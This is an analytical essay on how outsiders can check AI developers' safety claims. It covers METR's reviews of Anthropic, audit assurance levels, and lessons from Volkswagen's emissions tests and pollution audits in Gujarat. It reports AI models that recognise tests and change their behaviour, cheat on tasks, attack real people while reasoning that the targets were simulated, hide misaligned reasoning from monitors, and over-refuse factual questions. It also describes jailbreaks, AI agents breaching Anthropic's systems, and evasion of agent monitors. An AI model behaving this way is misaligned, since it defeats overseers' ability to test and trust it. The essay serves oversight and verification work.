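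AISI's own attacks are better evidence for an outsider, because the institute does not sell the models. Its experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, about a 40-fold increase, according to a December 2025 UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office, who are not specialist attackers, got past the safeguards of four chatbots, though not for biology.

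Results like these support a more modest behavior claim than "the model will not help". A developer could say that, as of a certain date, a skilled attacker needs at least a certain number of hours to get serious help with a biological weapon. Outsiders can test that claim, and it becomes more reassuring as the number of hours rises. Similarly, if nobody collects a $15,000 prize, the attack would probably have taken more than $15,000 worth of the participants' time, but that amount would hardly discourage a state.

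### What Cathedral reached

Open tests of security claims are rare because few people may lawfully attack a company's network, whereas anyone can query a chatbot. One such test became public on October 26, 2026, when Cathedral, a months-old security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. Cathedral had worked under a program in which Anthropic lets researchers look for weaknesses.

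The two companies agree that the agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other firms and reached systems for sales, staffing and IT. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but said they had not reached the source code, the weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

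Cathedral presents the entry as a sign that defenses around vital American technology lag far behind new methods of attack. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the program's rules and did not disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

The "under 12 hours" in the headlines may understate how long the attack took. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the suppliers' software when that failed. If so, the failure is mild evidence that Anthropic's own defenses work, though the account comes from Anthropic. The company also said that its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported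 it, and that it cut off access the same day. Other activity may have gone unnoticed.

Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic wants customers to trust it. Cathedral sells security to companies and the government, has contracts with three federal agencies and is valued by investors at $1.4 billion, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. The points on which they agree deserve the most weight, because each is conceding something. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, read the draft at the newspaper's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the problem was real and common to many companies, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

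Cathedral, with $160 million from investors, has the resources of the well-funded criminal group in the sample security claim, and it did not get the weights. But a tester that stops once it has made its point doesn't show how far a thief could have gotten. Employees' messages and job details could also help a thief plan the next step. The episode refutes any broad claim that Anthropic keeps such attackers out of its internal systems. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about the weights, but it should lower confidence in it.

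A foreign government might want to read those Slack messages for a different reason, because they might reveal a project the company never announced. Few companies would authorize outsiders to test whether they could discover such a project this way.

### Models that recognize tests

The results of behavioral tests carry over to real use only if the model acts the same way in both. Many models now detect signs of a test, such as a scenario that is too tidy or an opportunity to misbehave that is too easy, and some then act differently. A model can acquire the ability to detect tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that detected emissions tests.

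In December 2026 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on AISI's tests of unreleased models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, or may believe it without behaving differently. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of its transcripts, the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

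In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result tentative.

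*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the other direction. It compares how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. Peralice's added sentence also told the model what was being measured, so the two findings are consistent.

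Tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is as well as better. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may do badly, but skeptics worry about one that guesses the purpose correctly and hides a problem. Guessing correctly is easy when the test concerns a well-known danger such as biological weapons.

Changing the tester does not solve this problem. If an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognizing every test of a certain kind and behaving well throughout, the 1/d limit caps the likelihood ratio at 2, even if ten rival laboratories all report clean results. The laboratories' honesty may be independent, but their results all depend on the same model's behavior. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability to recognize tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an American official has the same reason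 to doubt a Chinese developer's results as a Chinese official has to doubt Anthropic's.

A bad result keeps most of its value as evidence even if the model thought it was in a test. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated reruns of the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. An outsider who is told that a model misbehaved only because it knew it was in a test should ask how the model would tell a test from real use next time.

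The problem is also smaller for some safeguards than for others. A separate filter that blocks answers about weapons has no goals to conceal, so its test results are a fair guide to how it performs in use, provided that the developer runs the same filter in both. It is much harder for outsiders to learn whether the model would behave well without the filter.

Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. A more direct check is to compare test results with records of real use. Hsu and Arnesen were able to do this because they work at OpenAI. Outside testers rarely see such records unless they work inside the company for a time, as some of METR's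 staff have.

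## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It started by reading documents, and by the end its staff were working inside the company. The reviews therefore show what a reviewer gains from closer access and how much of that other people get to see.

Anthropic did not pay for these reviews. METR is funded by donations, refuses them from employees of frontier developers, and has taken no funding from AI companies. It does use a large quantity of free tokens from those companies, which meter the use of their models in tokens. A developer therefore can't threaten METR's salaries, but it can withdraw the free tokens and METR's access.

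### Four reviews of documents

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic supplied the unredacted draft, a critique by one of its own teams and samples of raw data from its alignment tests. METR then listed the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. These included that no training had quietly reduced the abilities under test, that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen, and that nobody had penalized the model for writing down misaligned thoughts.

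The list led Anthropic to correct an error about its own training. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing suspicious thoughts may learn to stop writing them while still acting on them, and monitors that read its reasoning would then detect less.

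METR had much weaker means of catching a lie. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic posted a call for volunteers on its internal Slack. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next. METR said its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

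METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. The final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR's main remaining disagreement was that the model might reason in misaligned ways "instinctually", without writing any of it down, and that the tests might not reveal this. Anthropic checked the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, which led to no changes. METR also judged Anthropic's redactions of its own report to be small and reasonable.

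*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, presents METR and the company's internal critics as two separate checks that reached the same conclusion. They reasoned separately, but both relied on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weak evidence that the information was complete.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that the public version left out. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and called several supporting claims weak. METR knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected more. It was confident in its conclusion partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

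METR's May 2026 review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

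In both the March and May reviews, METR based its agreement partly on evidence from outside the report it was reviewing. A skeptic who reads only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would therefore give the company's argument too much credit.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey results that Anthropic had only summarized. METR did not assess whether leaving this material out was appropriate. A report without redactions isn't necessarily more open than one with many, because a company can leave evidence out instead of redacting it.

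The October 2026 review, on misalignment, was the least extensive. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because outsiders may see only the reviews a company finds acceptable and can't tell a suppressed review from one that never took place. The critical review in May is some evidence that Anthropic does not suppress unfavorable reviews.

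### New terms for access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company followed its safety practices. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into that summer.

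Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything, as it had when redacting its risk reports. Evaluators are supposed to see the withheld information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions with reasons. Anthropic wants them to be expert in testing frontier models and independent, which means they can't own shares in the company they evaluate.

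According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, while Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, not only access. Repeatable tests are especially important to skeptics outside the company because they can run the tests themselves, which they can't do with eleven weeks of conversations and internal charts.

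METR published its own approach to risk assessment on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement. The approach allows METR to tell readers whether a developer has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers still can't see that material, but a developer would have to get METR to lie or stay silent about its terms to pass off a heavily redacted review as complete.

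Reviewers with access can also test a company's defenses by attacking them. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. A skeptic can learn more from these exercises than from a favorable opinion, because the reviewers tried to make the defenses fail and succeeded.

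### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most ambitious review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models improve twice as fast, the company and everyone else have half as long to find a problem before a more capable model arrives.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR made its estimate. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on it full-time. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed METR forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

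METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was AECI, which combines scores from many benchmarks and is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
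| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The range in the table runs from 1.1 times, which would mean very little has changed, to 2.9 times, which would mean a year of work now yields almost three years of progress at the old rate.

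Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The newer internal models, which outsiders cannot test, make that argument much harder.

Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi, was also surprised that the finding had surprised METR, whose team had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's surprise makes the estimate more credible, since reviewers who reach a conclusion far from what they expected are less likely to have been looking for confirmation. It does not help persuade a critic such as Sharka, who would see the finding as an advertisement and want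 to know whether Anthropic chose which data METR saw.

### The evidence readers did not get

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up.

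METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see what kind of evidence is missing, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR could discuss the AECI analysis but, according to Mowshowitz, not most of Anthropic's data on possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have little besides METR's word for one of the assessment's central conclusions, that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further.

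METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to combine it. Other experts might therefore reach a different view from the same evidence, but they can't currently see it.

The redactions were far heavier than in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. As METR gained access to more sensitive material, it learned more but could pass on a smaller share of the evidence that had convinced it.

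Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good if it is sincere. Describing what makes research faster could help competitors speed up too, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. But this justifies withholding evidence only from rivals and the public, not from a legislature that can keep it confidential. On November 27, 2026, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to ask for the unredacted report. In the United States, Mowshowitz supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee that read the full text could tell whether the redactions concealed trade secrets or embarrassing information. It would have more authority than METR but much less expertise, and everyone else would be relying on its judgment.

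### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also made it possible to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which outside readers could not have done themselves. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with METR's description of the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

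So "not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible but misleading. Someone told "less than 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, when the company was in fact at the threshold, with a factor of about 2 and possibly more. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This kind of misleading statement is the hardest for outsiders to catch because nothing in it is false.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Both judgments can be right, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment and wrote that the "dramatic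 acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current models. This brought the company close to METR's position within five days of the review, but it did not concede that its August report had been wrong.

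### Rivals as reviewers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual outer safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, up to 70% of the time on one set of tests.

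A competitor has the skill to find faults and no commercial reason to hide them, so its praise is unusually persuasive. But outsiders learned little from the exchange except how the models behaved. Neither company let the other examine its training records, security or unreleased models, and it is hard to imagine either doing so. Each also knew that the other was about to publish an assessment of its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. A foreign government might object that two American companies share an interest in looking responsible.

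### Whether companies act on what reviewers find

A review can be accurate without making anyone safer. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined what happened after outsiders found problems. It covered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

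Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The team documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those involved binding action.

The study counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding. Companies may have fixed many of these problems quietly or for other reasons, so the 86% may overstate the share they ignored. This distinction matters less to skeptics, who can't treat a fix as evidence if they can't see it. A developer could address this with little effort by publishing a list of outside findings and what it did about each.

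The visible effects of METR's reviews have mostly been changes to documents. Anthropic corrected its account of the training pressure in 2025, and METR expected it to revise the public versions of both reports that METR reviewed in the spring of 2026. A better report helps readers judge the risk, but it reduces the risk only if someone then changes the model, the safeguards or the schedule.

### Why a skeptic might reject the reviewer too

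A skeptic who relies on METR still has to trust that METR is honest and competent, and that Anthropic showed METR the right things. But the skeptic no longer has to take Anthropic's word that it interpreted its evidence fairly, because METR interpreted the evidence again.

The 1/d limit makes the last condition very important. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer is dishonest and a 5% chance that the reviewer would approve anything. If a dishonest developer can always fool the reviewer, an unsafe model gets an automatic pass 52.5% of the time (d), so a favorable review has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.9. The limit for the developer's own report would be 2, so the review adds nothing. If the reviewer would catch a dishonest developer 80% of the time, d falls to 14.5% and the limit rises to 6.9.

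METR admitted in 2025 that a developer could game its review, which put the review near the bad end of this range for anyone who suspected Anthropic of lying. The review was still valuable to anyone who only suspected Anthropic of being mistaken, and it did find a mistake. The November assessment should have been better at catching dishonesty as well, because a false story is harder to keep up over eleven weeks and fifteen interviews while reviewers use the company's internal tools. But most of the evidence still came from Anthropic, which also limits what METR could say about the absence claim. Reviewers with access to compute data might notice a training run that didn't fit, but only if the data covered all of the company's chips.

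In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written soon after Amodei's promise, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules.

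The objection about authority is the strongest of these. Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. A reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if it is unpaid. The social ties also give reviewers a reason to be gentle, although a small field relies on those ties to produce competent reviewers. METR had about $71 million in new funding commitments by August 2026, so money may not limit staffing for long, but two and a half people is still a small team to review a large company.

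METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it is given. It told readers in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in November that the August report had been less informative than it should have been. These criticisms are stronger evidence than its agreement, just as a developer's admissions are stronger evidence than its reassurances. Yet in every review with a published conclusion on catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. An honest reviewer would report this if the risk really was low, but so would a captured one, so METR's consistent agreement can't show whether it is independent.

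Even a perfectly independent reviewer would have to rely on judgment to assess the risk of loss of control. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardized claims about this risk that a reviewer could mark true or false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring it. Safety standards can't develop if reviewers' judgment is opaque. On this view, the November redactions deprived readers of a few charts and, more damagingly, denied other researchers the chance to argue with METR about what the charts meant.

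Hostile governments may insist on sending their own reviewers. That would address the doubts about METR's friendships, but a developer's secrets could be stolen from any reviewer who learns them. METR (2026) reported two security near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive. A developer that admitted reviewers from several rival states would have to worry about attacks on all of them, and about whether some of the reviewers had come to steal.

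## Audits: levels of assurance, who pays, and the rules adopted so far

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, on terms the two negotiated. In industries with a long history of auditing, someone other than the audited company usually decides who may audit, what they must examine and how they report it. AI has few rules on these matters. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. They want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, so that they can check a developer's claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

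### Four levels of assurance

Their paper grades audits by how much confidence they give, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in how long the audit lasts, what the auditors see, and how much they accept from the company without checking.

At AAL-1, a small team examines one system, typically for a few weeks. The auditors query several versions of the model with its safety filters on and off, run their own tests for dangerous abilities, and read a limited set of internal documents. They can find abilities that standard methods bring out, or obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. But they accept most of the company's statements without checking them, so they would miss an undisclosed model or deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

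An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get "gray-box" access, which lets them see part of the model's inner workings, and they can remove all its safeguards. They also read incident records and unredacted safety cases, and interview staff from several departments. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests to check that it ran them as described. They check the identity claim, that customers are getting the model the auditors examined, by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs. The auditors should catch negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore. But they assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

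AAL-3 auditors may examine anything. The lead auditor stays for years, has white-box access to every model and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. With adequate compute accounting, the auditors could report that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size (the absence claim). They would detect most concealment, but a company could still fool them by compromising the monitoring equipment, tampering with its chips or colluding with others.

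AAL-4 auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect buildings without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power. They also use hardware and cryptographic tools to check the company's records. They aim to catch even fairly small hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" confirmation and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards. Auditors could still miss an evasion method they had not anticipated.

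| Level | Length of audit | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable at once |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

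The paper says that "a very skeptical party" would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. Such a party believes the company would take any opportunity to cut corners or deceive its auditors, which is roughly how a hostile government thinks. Only AAL-4 is meant for that audience. The paper recommends AAL-2 for the leading companies in the near term. That would help a customer or regulator who worries about carelessness, but it would do little for a skeptic who suspects fraud, because AAL-2 auditors assume there is none. The foreign government in the earlier example needed d, the chance of an automatic pass, to be below about 0.12%. Nobody has measured d for an audit at any level, so even AAL-4 might not be enough.

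The main obstacles are that some of the methods do not exist yet and that companies would have to open nearly everything to outsiders. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues are very unsure of their cost estimates, but $5 million a year would be only 0.1% of the $5 billion release in the earlier example.

A high assurance level means that the auditor can be confident in its findings, not that the findings are favorable. An AAL-4 auditor could be almost certain that a company's safeguards are poor. A company could also pass an AAL-4 audit against a standard so weak that passing means little.

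### True findings that mislead about the company

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still leave readers with the wrong idea of how dangerous the company is. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they describe four types:

- *Portfolio blindness:* the auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and treat it as typical. Developers also run research models, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A glowing audit of Fable 5 last summer would have told readers nothing about the more capable Model 2.
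- *Configuration drift:* the system changes after the audit, even if the weights do not. The developer might give the model a new tool, relax a filter or change which model answers which questions.
- *Non-compositional safety:* parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may help someone who spreads the task over several accounts in harmless-looking pieces. The error can also run the other way, since strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe.
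- *Boundary mismatch:* the product is secure but the company isn't. An auditor who tests the logins and abuse monitoring of a public service learns little about the machines that store the weights.

Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic is close to the last of these, because Cathedral's agents got in through suppliers' software, which an audit of Claude's public interface would not have covered.

The paper proposes auditing the whole company, including its chips and how it makes decisions. Certificates would lapse when the facts behind them changed. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and Anthropic replaced its June model, Fable 5, with Fable 5.2 by November, so an auditor who certified only Fable 5 could have finished just as it became obsolete.

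If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditing standards already allow. This is Grossman's reasoning about the box of apples. It works better for audits than for published reports because an auditor knows what access the company refused, while readers of a safety report often don't know what is missing.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

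The best evidence on how pay affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a certified private auditor, whom each plant chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants and published the results in 2013.

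About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules. Each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% really did. At least 52 of every 59 offending plants (88%) must therefore have passed. Compliant plants were at most about 1.1 times as likely to pass as offending ones, so a pass was almost no evidence of compliance. The state had certified these auditors, so certification alone was not enough to make them honest.

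Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If the improvement was the same for particulates, offending plants' chance of passing would have fallen from 88% to about 18%, and the maximum likelihood ratio would have risen to between 5 and 6. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives changed their reports, rather than the new rules attracting more honest auditors.

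The plants also polluted less, evidently because honest reports had made polluting riskier. Their emissions fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Central payment would be the easiest to copy in AI. Brundage and colleagues say the money could come from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy, or customers in high-stakes fields. Insurers have reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that caps its payout or excludes AI harms, as some now do, has much less reason to care about a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these models, but they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

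Random assignment is less useful when there are so few auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, the specialized organizations that test frontier AI probably employed only a few hundred people in total at the end of 2025. There might be only two or three qualified teams to choose from for an assignment.

Back-checks are even harder to do for AI. A second team can remeasure the dust from a smokestack. A second AI auditor could rerun tests of what a model can do, but two honest experts may disagree about the chance that it is hiding its goals, and neither has a true figure to compare with. Each extra team would need access to the developer's secrets. Gujarat's regulator could also penalize a plant that failed, so the reports had consequences.

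### How Volkswagen passed its tests

An honest auditor can still approve a product that behaves well only during the test. American regulators tested cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers at a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and then turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

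In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagen models greatly exceeded the emissions limit. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would not have revealed this. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators had retested the cars and threatened not to approve the next year's models.

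AI auditors could copy part of this by using ordinary customer accounts that the developer doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues also suggest testing in secure environments where the developer can't see the questions and so can't train its model on them. These precautions make it harder for a company to cheat, but the model may still respond differently depending on who is testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who they were apparently talking to. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

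Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors have to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was not convinced by having people review samples of real conversations, because it doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right. The road tests caught Volkswagen because the cars were already polluting, but a regulator worried about biological weapons would want to discover the danger before the model helps someone build one.

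Outsiders also cannot borrow a developer's internal models the way anyone could borrow a Volkswagen, so they have no equivalent of the road test for some of the systems that worry them most.

### The rules and commitments so far

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report calls this a critical first step and argues that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Without enough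 competent people to check the companies' claims, the state would have to take most of them on trust.

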